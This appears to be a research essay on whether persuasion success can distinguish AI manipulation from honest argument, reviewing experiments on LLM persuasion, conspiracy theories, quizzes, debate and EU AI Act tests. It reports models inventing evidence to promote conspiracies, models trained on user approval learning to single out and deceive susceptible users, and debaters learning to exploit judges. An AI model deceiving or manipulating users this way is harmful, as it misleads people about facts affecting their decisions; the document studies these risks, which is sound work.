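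The models seem to have formed a general impression of each reply and reported it under all six headings. They were told to assume that a strategy was absent unless they were sure of it, yet scores under every heading cluster between 6 and 8, and a 1 is extremely rare. Winning replies also scored higher than losing ones under all six headings, for all five models. For o3, the winners' lead was 0.50 points for distraction and 0.48 for justification. If these scores measured tactics, people on ChangeMyView would be rewarding distraction as much as reasons, which seems less likely.

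The strategies may still have helped the models judge replies. In another test, Labruna and colleagues had four of the models score each reply six times using long, general instructions that named no strategies. All four were less accurate than with the strategies, Gemma by about five points but Gemini 1.5 by only a tenth of a point. Perhaps thinking about one strategy at a time makes a model read more carefully. That would make the strategies useful for getting good judgments from a language model, but it wouldn't show that they win deltas.

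To check that the scores reflect real strategies, the researchers applied the method to 536 news articles that people had labelled. They chose a cut-off for each strategy to turn its scores into a yes or no, and the results matched the human labels better than a single question did (an F1 of 0.72 against 0.66). But for three of the four models they tested, the best cut-off for manipulative wording was 0 on a scale that starts at 1, so those models labelled every article as containing it. They were right 91% of the time because nearly all the articles did contain some. For distraction, the cut-off for the same three models was 9.05, so only a 10 counted as a yes, and a 10 occurred once in the whole ChangeMyView test.

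Strategy scores did worse at predicting donations. On Persuasion for Good, a network trained to predict each donation from the scores had an R² of −0.19, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than predicting the average donation every time. The network reached an R² of 0.81 when predicting final ratings in Anthropic's data, but there it also received the reader's first rating.

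### Concession, empathy and a forecast worse than the average

Freeborn and colleagues labelled strategies and success separately, which makes their results easier to interpret. A language model read each ChangeMyView reply and described each of its strategies in a word or two. The researchers and a model sorted the resulting phrases, more than 1,700 in all, into ten categories. The model then marked which categories each reply used, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate how each category related to the chance of a delta.

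| Strategy | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 | < 0.001 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 | < 0.001 |
| Establishing credibility and authority | +0.07 | 0.298 |
| Emotional appeals and manipulation | +0.02 | 0.805 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 | 0.029 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 | < 0.001 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 | < 0.001 |

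(The other three categories had no significant relationship with deltas.)

A positive coefficient means that replies using the strategy won deltas more often than otherwise similar replies. In a simple model, a coefficient of +0.86 would multiply the odds of a delta by about 2.4. That is only a rough guide here, because the researchers' model also lets a strategy's effect vary with how likely a delta already seemed.

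The "emotional appeals and manipulation" category can't show that manipulation fails to win deltas, because it includes emotional language, personal attacks and rhetorical questions. It might cover an honest reply that asks "Who decides what counts as reckless?" but would exclude a polite reply with an invented source. The category was also rare, so the data provide little evidence about it either way.

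Deflection is more informative because it can be compared with the distraction scores from Labruna and colleagues. Replies that deflected won fewer deltas, while replies with higher distraction scores won more. The two categories are similar but not identical, and these opposite results are a good reason to doubt that both numbers measure the same tactic.

Concession may help because it shows the poster that the challenger has listened, as Freeborn and colleagues interpret it. But challengers may concede more when a discussion is already friendly, and friendly discussions produce more deltas. The regression includes the strategies and a language model's forecast, but it has no separate terms for the reply's length, how early it arrived or the challenger's reputation, all of which matter on this forum.

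The forecast came from Llama models that read part of a discussion and estimated the chance that it would end in a delta. The researchers judged these forecasts by their Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a delta and 0 for none. Lower is better. The Brier skill score compares this with a simple reference:

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the forecasts / Brier score of the reference)

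A skill score compares forecasts with a reference, usually a forecaster who gives the overall success rate every time. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and a negative score is worse.

Suppose three of ten discussions end in a delta. The reference forecast is 0.3 for every discussion, which gives a Brier score of (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10, or 0.21. Another forecaster gives a probability of 0.9 for four discussions, two of which end in a delta, and 0.1 for the other six, one of which does. That forecaster's Brier score is 0.25, so the skill score is 1 − 0.25/0.21, or about −0.19. Seven of the ten forecasts were on the correct side of 0.5, but the forecaster was far too confident. Forecasts of 0.5 for the same four discussions and 0.17 for the same six would raise the skill score to about +0.13.

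The Llama forecasts initially had skill scores of −0.35 for the larger model and −0.22 for the smaller one. Adjusting the forecasts using a small amount of data, which should correct this kind of overconfidence, raised the scores to −0.03 and −0.02. Predicting the average every time would still have been slightly better, which suggests that the models could hardly tell promising discussions from unpromising ones.

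These scores are for the forecasts made without strategy labels. Freeborn and colleagues report that adding the strategies improved prediction, but they give no skill score for the improved forecasts, so it is unclear whether those forecasts beat the reference. They also acknowledge that language models both labelled the strategies and made the forecasts, so a model's assumptions about what is persuasive could influence both.

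### Other attempts to link style to success

Moore and colleagues scored the messages in their conversations for appeals to logic, emotion and authority, and compared the scores with how far participants' ratings moved. Appeals to authority were associated with smaller shifts, though with only 32 people the result barely reached significance (p = 0.048). They found the same pattern in 750 debates from an earlier experiment. Logic and emotion had no clear relationship with change in either set. On ChangeMyView, credibility appeals had no clear effect and logical reasoning was associated with slightly fewer deltas. The studies disagree on which of the classical appeals matters, but none of the appeals seems to help persuasion much.

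*Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores texts with word lists and simple rules instead of using a language model as a judge. A program finds 55 features in a text and uses them to score it on 15 dimensions, such as evidence, politeness, and scarcity and urgency. Many of the features count how often certain words or phrases occur per 100 words or so. Two matches give a score of about 0.63 out of 1, and each further match adds less. The same text always gets the same score, and a researcher can trace the score back to particular words.

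The features predicted success to some degree across four datasets that measured it differently. Certain dimensions were related to success in several datasets, while for others the relation varied with the topic or the side the argument took. Gong and colleagues note that the scores describe rhetoric and don't establish whether a claim is true or an argument is good. Dana's messages A and B would get practically the same score for evidence, though one cites a real inspection report and the other an invented one.

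Two earlier studies of ChangeMyView found no strong connection between telling a story and winning a delta, according to *ARGUS*, although people also expect this tactic to work. This may be because "contains a story" is too crude a label. *ARGUS* therefore had annotators rate six narrative features, including suspense and how far a text centres on clear characters, in 620 posts and comments, and then trained programs to find such features across the forum.

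Seven annotators disagreed even on whether a text contained a story, with a kappa of 0.40. When the researchers sorted them into two groups with similar habits, kappa rose to 0.50 in one group and 0.61 in the other. Some annotators were consistently stricter than others, so part of the disagreement came from different ideas of what a story is. A correlation between stories and deltas would therefore depend partly on whose idea of a story the researcher used.

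### How much one label reveals about the other

Someone picking the winning reply on ChangeMyView would be right half the time by guessing and 61 to 65% of the time using the strategy scores. But counting words would get them to about 60%, and the strategy scores are partly general judgments of persuasiveness, so knowing the tactics alone would probably help less than those figures suggest.

Inferring tactics from success is even harder than predicting success from tactics. In the DeepMind policy experiments, about 51% of the people who began on the opposite side from the model had talked to the version told to manipulate. Among the people in this group who changed their minds, the share was 53%. Knowing that a person changed their mind therefore barely helps to identify which version they talked to, even though one version used more than three times as many cues as the other.

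These figures cover only the tactics that researchers chose to look for, and the labels are unreliable enough that the true links may be somewhat stronger. Even a stronger link in recorded conversations wouldn't show that a tactic works, because people and models adapt their tactics to how a conversation is going. This is also why the guilt appeals in the example above looked harmful.

To test a tactic, someone other than the speaker has to decide when it appears. Chen and Eger came close to this when they changed an argument's emotional tone and tried to keep its content the same. The DeepMind experiments randomized the instruction to manipulate, so their comparison between the two versions of the model is much stronger evidence than their correlations. But that instruction covered several cues at once and may have changed other things about the replies, such as how many reasons they gave.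 An experiment on a single cue would need two versions of the model that behave alike except that one uses, say, false urgency at random moments. Without such an experiment, researchers can use the finding that maligning others went with more opinion change to choose which cue to test next, but not to conclude that the cue changed anyone's mind.

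## Where success fails to separate manipulation from good argument

Better labels and experiments would remove some of the noise, so researchers may yet find a closer link between tactics and success. But cleaner data on success still won't show which messages are manipulative, because that depends on how a message influences people, and an effect-based label records only whether it did.

Message A (the true inspection report) and Message B (the invented one) both change Dana's mind, so both get the label "persuaded". Treating that label as a sign of manipulation misclassifies A, and treating it as a sign of good argument misclassifies B. Message C, the guilt trip, doesn't change her mind, so it gets the label "did not persuade" and is left out of any list of successes, although its author tried to manipulate her.

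Total counts of persuaded users hide the same mistakes. Suppose a company tests three models on 100 users each. The first cites true reports and persuades 30 people. The second invents its reports and also persuades 30. The third tries to shame all 100 users and persuades five. Ranking the models by success puts the first two in a tie and makes the third look safest, even though it tried to manipulate every user.

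Success could still be a useful clue if manipulation usually failed and good arguments usually worked. Several large experiments now make it possible to check this. The argument against relying on success also assumes that manipulation depends on the means used, but some philosophers give more weight to results.

### How much do results matter to the definition?

Many of the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy support the assumption. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator uses reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason can succeed as well as a good one or better. Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to the reasons they have, so that people either do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. Dana is in the second position after reading B. The supports are corroded, but she believes this because of a report that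 doesn't exist.

These philosophers disagree about what state of mind manipulation requires. Suppose a neighbour finds Message B online, believes it and forwards it to Dana. Mills holds that a manipulator knows the reasons are bad, so the neighbour isn't one. Others think it is enough that the belief is faulty, whatever the sender thinks. Michael Klenk thinks people manipulate when they influence somebody without caring whether their method reveals good reasons, which might include a neighbour who never wondered whether the report was real. The effect-based label is "persuaded" whichever account is right.

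Anne Barnhill gives results a larger role. She defines manipulation as making someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal in ways that are typically, or in the circumstances probably, against that person's interests. Shlomo Cohen doesn't think manipulation has a strict definition. He lists features that make an influence more or less manipulative, including unwanted effects on the target.

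Applying these accounts takes information that a record of success doesn't contain. Suppose a model talks two users into moving their savings into a risky fund. One won't need the money for 30 years, and the other has to pay a deposit on a flat next month. The label "persuaded" fits both. To apply Barnhill's definition, a coder has to know whether the change was against the user's interests, and the corpora built from deltas, votes and donations don't record that. Barnhill also writes "typically", so a coder should look at the kind of influence as well as how one case turned out.

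Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. "Process harm" is the damage done by undermining someone's reasoning, which in their view occurs even if the attempt fails. "Outcome harm" requires the attempt to change the person's belief or behaviour and the change to be bad for that person. A label based on an argument's effect helps establish that a change occurred, but not that the change was bad for the person or that process harm occurred.

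### The EU's test

Legislators have their own reasons to care about harm, since a ban on every misleading sentence would be hard to enforce. Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that these conditions are cumulative, so neither a deceptive technique nor significant harm is enough on its own.

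If an AI system had written Dana's three messages, the test would probably clear all of them:

| Condition | A: true report | B: invented report | C: guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | No | Yes | Arguably |
| Aim or effect of distorting behaviour | No | Yes | Perhaps the aim |
| Significant harm, or likely harm | No | Probably not | Probably not |

The result for B would change if its invented report said that a safe medicine was poisonous and Dana stopped taking it.

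Evidence of success matters here. The phrase "would not have otherwise taken" refers to what the person would have done without the system. A comparison group can show this for people on average, but not for Dana in particular. The condition about technique requires different evidence. *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, reports that under the Commission's guidelines, a distortion has to go beyond "lawful persuasion" to be prohibited. A regulator with only a success rate couldn't tell whether a system had gone beyond lawful persuasion.

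A rating taken five minutes after a conversation would also miss most harms that accumulate over time, which the EU AI Act covers in a recital (an explanatory paragraph).

### Arguing for right and wrong answers

Political opinions make it hard to compare true with false persuasion, because people disagree about which opinions are right. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions with checkable answers. In the main experiment, 888 people answered ten two-option questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for being right. 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they argued for.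 Quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful, but they were not allowed to search the web.

At first sight, people saw through a lot of the deception. When Claude argued for the right answer, quiz takers chose it 88.6% of the time, and when it argued for the wrong answer, they chose that 45.7% of the time. But people working alone already chose the right answer 70.2% of the time, so the fair comparison is with them:

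| Persuader | Right answers, working alone | After an argument for the right answer | After an argument for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) |

(DeepSeek took part in a follow-up experiment with some different questions.)

Human persuaders lowered quiz takers' accuracy when arguing for wrong answers by as much as they raised it when arguing for right ones. Averaged over both cases, their quiz takers got 70.2% right, the same as people working alone. Anyone who could recognise the dishonest arguments would have done better, by taking the good advice and ignoring the rest. Claude lowered accuracy slightly more than it raised it, and DeepSeek lowered it about twice as much as it raised it.

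The figures don't quite fit together. Following an honest persuader means answering correctly, so the 88.6% and the 82.4% for Claude ought to match. The forecasting questions may explain the gap, but it is still a reason not to rely on differences of a few points. There was also more room for harm than for improvement, because most answers would have been right without persuasion. Assuming that Claude pushed nobody away from the answer it argued for, it corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong (12.2 of 29.8) and misled people on about 22% of those that would have been right (15.1 of 70.2). Quiz takers were therefore harder to mislead than to correct. That isn't surprising, since some of the people who would have been wrong were presumably guessing and had no reason to keep their answer.

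### Into a conspiracy theory and out of it

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, a result that Liu and colleagues cite as an example of truthful persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, as randomly assigned. Choosing people who were unsure made the comparison fairer, because believers and sceptics differ in many other ways.

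Two of the four experiments used GPT-4o with permission to lie, once with its safeguards removed and once with them in place. A third used GPT-4o with instructions to make only accurate claims. The last compared four newer models, which were also allowed to invent evidence. A separate model with web access rated the accuracy of the claims.

| Model | Rise in belief when promoting the theory | Fall in belief when debunking it | False claims when promoting |
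|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 3.6% |

Without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was as good at talking people into a conspiracy theory as out of it. The experiments had no comparison group, but Costello and colleagues point to earlier work with the same design, in which people who discussed something unrelated hardly changed their belief. One participant's confidence that the government was spreading chemicals from planes to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence. This is a real example of Message B, and it would count as a large success under an effect-based label.

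Success was also not a reliable sign of honesty among the debunkers. When GPT-4o without safeguards argued against conspiracy theories, 11.8% of its checkable claims were false. The theories were nearly always false too, so some participants came to a more accurate opinion partly because of invented evidence. Their case is closer to B than to A, even though they benefited from the conversation.

Asking participants how good the arguments were would not have solved the problem, because the ratings didn't consistently favour either side. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories at 4.11 out of 5 and the arguments against them at 3.84. In the pooled data from all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the model did as instructed, participants gave the AI better ratings overall for debunking.

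GPT-5.2 lowered belief when asked to raise it because it mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. When GPT-4o had to be accurate, it also failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of conversations, often because the accurate facts it brought up went against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o did argue for the theory, and its effect was still 64% of the standard model's. An honest persuader was therefore at a disadvantage when the case was bad, but most of the advantage for truth came from how the model behaved, not from participants noticing falsehoods.

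### When success becomes the target

A company could use labels of success to train a model as well as to test it. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a related risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models to win the approval of simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only about 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved acceptably with the rest. Approval isn't the same as opinion change, but training on either one rewards a reply for its effect on the listener. A strategy that a model used on one person in fifty would barely change a success rate averaged over all users.

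*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) recorded opinion change in three experiments. In these, 76,977 British adults talked about a political issue with one of 19 models and rated their agreement before and after. A model with web access then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

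To make models more persuasive, the researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each participant's opinion had moved. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, at any point in a conversation, how much a reply would change the listener's belief. When a model talked to new participants, it drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one predicted to change the participant's belief most. The prediction did not take into account whether the reply was true.

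They also tried simple imitation, by training models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. Other comparisons show how accuracy changed when persuasion went up for different reasons:

| What the researchers compared | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies by predicted belief change (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on successful conversations (Llama models) | No clear change | +4.9 points |
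| GPT-4o from March 2025 against GPT-4o from August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Telling a large Llama model to invent information | No clear change | −2.5 points |

Choosing replies by their predicted success made the Llama models more persuasive and slightly less accurate, by 2.2 points. The gain in persuasion was much smaller for models that companies had already trained heavily. Accuracy dropped more between the two versions of GPT-4o, but that drop came from OpenAI's own training, for purposes the company hasn't explained, so we can't tell from it what training for persuasion does.

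Imitation gained nothing, much as in the Zurich experiment with the model trained on winning comments.

The bottom row suggests that false claims don't persuade better than true ones. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims added further persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. But a model that tries to make as many claims as possible also makes more inaccurate ones. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. For the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, the researchers estimate that 29.7% of claims would be inaccurate, against 16.0% on average.

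It isn't obvious that these by-products count as manipulation, since nobody told the models to lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tries many versions of a website and keeps whatever increases some behaviour, such as buying a product. The algorithm has no intentions, but it could end up with methods that we would call manipulative if a person had picked them. Some philosophers deny that this is manipulation, some call it manipulation in a looser sense, and others blame the designer for taking too little care. Klenk's idea of manipulation as influence without concern for good reasons fits, almost literally, a system that ranks replies only by their predicted effect. On that view, the training makes the system manipulative even when everything it says is true, which may be stricter than most people would accept.

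### Do people resist bad arguments?

The best reply is that people aren't easily fooled. They tend to find strong arguments more persuasive than weak ones, and true claims usually have better evidence behind them than false ones. So success should be some evidence that a message is good, even though bad messages sometimes persuade people, and defenders of effect-based labels don't need to claim more than that.

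How much evidence it is depends on how often honest and manipulative messages succeed:

odds that a successful message is honest = odds before knowing that it succeeded × (success rate of honest messages / success rate of manipulative messages)

Suppose three in four messages are honest, so the odds that a message is honest are 3 to 1. If honest messages persuade 40% of people and manipulative ones 20%, the odds for a successful message rise to 6 to 1. If both persuade 40%, the odds stay at 3 to 1, so success is no evidence of either honesty or manipulation. For A and B, the ratio of persuasion rates is 1 because Dana reads practically the same text.

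In the DeepMind policy experiments, the ratio between the two versions of the model was also close to 1, since the version told to use manipulative cues changed minds about as often as the other. The ratio was higher in the quiz, at about 1.9, because quiz takers followed Claude 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. But people working alone chose right answers 70.2% of the time and wrong ones 29.8%, a ratio of about 2.4. Somebody choosing an answer alone would therefore be better evidence that it was right than somebody choosing it after hearing Claude argue for it. Most of the evidence comes from what people already knew, and Claude's arguments weakened it.

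Success separates debunking from promotion better when only large changes in belief are counted. In the first conspiracy experiment, 16% of the people who heard a theory debunked moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard it promoted. If equal numbers of people hear each kind of conversation, roughly 70% of the large changes come from debunking. Costello and colleagues think that promoting a theory convinced many people that it might have some merit, while debunking got a smaller number to give it up.

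People were also more careful about what they would share in public. In the last experiment, they wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, though nobody posted anything. Debunking reduced the share who would post in favour of the theory by about 24 percentage points, while none of the four models raised it by more than nine points when arguing for the theory. The same people's private beliefs had moved about as far in both directions. Labelling these conversations by what people were willing to post would therefore show a much clearer advantage for truth than labelling them by belief.

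Liu and colleagues found that people learned to resist Claude's wrong advice during the quiz. They followed it less and less, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, but did not clearly become less willing to follow its right advice. After quiz takers had held on to a correct answer with at least 80% confidence while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Part of that gap may exist because people who know a lot are harder to persuade anyway, but there was no such gap with human persuaders. People can learn this way only if they know some of the answers. Dana can't, because she has never inspected a bridge and has no previous reports from B's author to compare with this one.

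After the first conspiracy experiment, the researchers told the participants GPT-4o had misled that it had done so, and had another copy of GPT-4o rebut the false claims. Their belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it was before the experiment. In the last experiment, the effects of debunking lasted through similar corrections. So a lasting change of mind is probably better evidence of good argument than an immediate one, if the person has heard a good rebuttal in the meantime. But the correction only worked because somebody knew which claims were false, and an effect-based label doesn't contain that information.

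The results support a weaker version of the reply. People can judge what is in front of them, such as whether a reason is relevant or the speaker is rude, so success is some evidence that an argument is good in those respects. They can rarely check facts during a conversation, so success is little evidence that the facts are true. They can also miss flaws in plain view, as the Dutch students did when they read the weakened examination arguments. The reply is probably strongest where listeners know the subject or can look things up, and weakest in a long conversation with a fluent model about something new to them.

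### Tactic labels miss the invented report too

This doesn't make a checklist of tactics a better way to detect manipulation. A coder who has only the text will label Message B an appeal to evidence, as Dana in effect did when she believed it. An influential account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence that the target couldn't easily become aware of. If that is right about even some cases, a coder who sees only what the target saw will have trouble spotting the manipulation in them.

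Adding fabricated evidence to the checklist would catch B, since somebody can look up the report, but it wouldn't catch every misleading message. In another version of the story, inspectors found corroded supports in 2009, the town replaced them a year later, and the bridge is now sound. Message D quotes the 2009 report accurately but doesn't mention the repair, and Dana changes her mind after reading it.

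| | A: true report | B: invented report | C: guilt | D: outdated report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect-based label | Persuaded | Persuaded | Did not persuade | Persuaded |
| Tactic label from the text alone | Appeal to evidence | Appeal to evidence | Guilt appeal | Appeal to evidence |
| Check of each claim | Passes | Fails | Nothing to check | Passes |
| Manipulation, by means | No | Yes | Yes, attempted | Yes, if the author knew of the repair |

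Costello and colleagues think GPT-4o paltered, meaning it used true statements to mislead, when they allowed it only accurate claims. In all three GPT-4o experiments, most of what the models said in favour of conspiracy theories was accurate. Among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, standard GPT-4o still raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as in its conversations overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar but milder worry, that choosing which accurate facts to present in advertising and public information might itself be manipulative.

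Every persuader has to leave something out, so a coder can't count each omission as paltering. The omission in D matters because, after the repair, the report no longer supports the argument. To label D as paltering, a coder would have to know about the repair and find out whether the author knew about it too.

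## What to record besides success

If a file holds only Message B and the label "persuaded", readers can't tell that the author invented the inspection report. Researchers can also record whether a persuader does better with true conclusions than with false ones, whether people keep their new opinion after learning how they were persuaded, whether they still hold it weeks later, and whether the message's factual claims are true. This takes more work than counting deltas, and none of these checks works in every case.

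### The same persuader on both sides

Suppose a researcher has a set of questions with known answers. Before each conversation, a coin toss decides whether the persuader argues for the right answer or a wrong one. The researcher then compares the two treatment effects:

truth gap = effect when arguing for the right answer − effect when arguing for a wrong answer

The coin toss matters because a persuader who could choose would probably take the easier side.

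| | Points moved towards truths | Points moved towards falsehoods | Average | Truth gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 12 | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| Model Y | 12 | 1 | 6.5 | 11 |

Model X moves people almost as far when it is wrong as when it is right, so its success is little evidence that it is right. Model Y persuades people much more when it is right, but a ranking by average success would put X first. A small gap between a model's success when right and when wrong doesn't prove manipulation, because a careful, polite argument for the wrong answer may also persuade people who know nothing about the subject.

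The gap is also harder to measure than a single effect. If each effect has a margin of error of 3 points, the gap's margin is about 4.2 points, so X's true gap could be anywhere from about −2 to 6.

The result also depends on what the audience already believes. In the quiz experiments by Liu and colleagues, participants' initial answers were more often right than wrong, which left more room to mislead them than to correct them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 hard two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. In three of the four experiments, the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer in the last conversation, and that answer was right about half the time.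 The table shows the two of these three experiments in which participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

| Adviser in the last conversation | Succeeded with the right answer | Succeeded with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, on questions people felt unsure about | 76% | 82% |
| GPT-5, on questions people felt sure about | 78% | 63% |
| Another participant, on questions people felt sure about | 65% | 33% |

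Only the gap for human advisers is clearly more than chance. The difference between their gap (32 points) and GPT-5's (15 points) could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that human advisers depend on the truth more than GPT-5 does. The table does suggest that listeners need some confidence in their own answer to resist a wrong argument, although the experiments also differed in their models and participants.

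The human advisers succeeded 26% of the time when they had to defend a wrong answer they had rejected themselves, compared with 43% when they had chosen the wrong answer. The evidence for this pattern is borderline, but if it holds, a neighbour who believes Message B could be more convincing than the person who made it up.

Users can't easily measure the truth gap for themselves. In another experiment, an assistant always used the last conversation to try to talk people out of a right answer. When participants had seen the correct answer after each earlier conversation, an assistant that had always been right succeeded 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong succeeded 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be chance. People rarely get prompt, clear feedback on medical or financial advice, so an assistant's bad record may do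 little to protect them.

The test has two drawbacks. Researchers have to mislead about half the participants and then correct the false beliefs, and they need questions with known answers. The question of whether Dana's town should keep its bridge has no known answer, since people could agree about the corrosion and still disagree about how much the bridge is worth to them. Researchers can test the factual parts of a dispute, such as the state of the supports. But a model's truth gap on engineering questions may not predict how it argues about what a town should value, and the table above shows that the gap can change even from one set of quiz questions to another.

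### When someone argues back

A user usually hears from one chatbot, and nobody in the conversation disputes its claims. AI safety researchers have tested debates in which a second model argues the other side, hoping that people could use them to supervise systems that know more than they do.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two language models read a science-fiction story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not see the story. For comparison, a single "consultant" argued for one answer, which was right in half the cases, while a judge asked questions.

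| Judges | Share correct with no help | With a consultant | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by having them write several drafts and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. That model had not seen the story, so it could not select for truth directly. The researchers compared the debaters using Elo ratings, which come from chess and are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale.

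Each debater got one rating for arguing the right answer and another for arguing the wrong one, on a scale where a debater with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. The truth gap is the first rating minus the second. As debaters became more persuasive, the gap grew and judges became more accurate. But selecting consultants for persuasiveness helped them more when they were wrong, and judges became less accurate.

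The same pressure to persuade had opposite effects depending on whether there was an opponent, which is a good reason to record whether anyone contested an argument. In Dana's case, an opponent could have answered the outdated report in Message D by mentioning that the town had since replaced the supports. But the judges in these tests of persuasiveness were language models. The experiments with people compared debate with consultancy and did not vary how persuasive the models were.

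The debaters also had help that Dana lacks. A program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. Message B works this way, so at least some of the benefit probably came from checking facts.

Later results are less consistent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. People who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The debate clearly helped, but 57.6% is not far above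 the 50% expected from guessing, and the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve.

Language models gained less as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also cite work by Wells and others in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems but taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Only one model debated in the experiment with people, so the experiment can't show whether a more persuasive debater would have made people more accurate.

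### Telling people what happened

Dana probably wouldn't mind learning that the author of Message A had wanted the bridge gone all along, but she would feel cheated if she learned that the author of Message B had invented the report. Researchers can measure this difference by telling people how someone persuaded them and then asking for their opinion again.

People seldom work out on their own that an assistant is deceiving them. Jones and colleagues asked participants whose assistant had always been wrong why it had made so many errors. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated honest mistakes at 5.7 and deliberate deception at 5.9, so they noticed the errors but couldn't tell whether the assistant had made them deliberately.

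*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people keep their choices after learning which products were sponsored. In the study, 2,012 regular eBook readers picked a book to receive from a catalogue in which a fifth of the books had been secretly marked as sponsored. Of those who used a chatbot instructed to push the sponsored books, 61.2% picked one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top. Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. They got the same choice again after being told which books were sponsored.

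In the groups whose chatbot pushed the sponsored books, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Since 30 to 39% had kept it the first time, this is a drop of about one seventh. Most people did not change their choice, possibly because the chatbot had found them books they liked, or because people tend to stick with a choice they have already made. The figures also include everyone who had picked an unsponsored book and had less to regret, so they may understate how many of the people the chatbot steered would have changed their minds.

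Manipulation doesn't become legitimate because the manipulated person endorses the result. Someone manipulated into choosing a book may have found new reasons to like it since, or may not want to admit a mistake. The opposite error is also possible, because a person can reject a sound argument out of annoyance with whoever made it.

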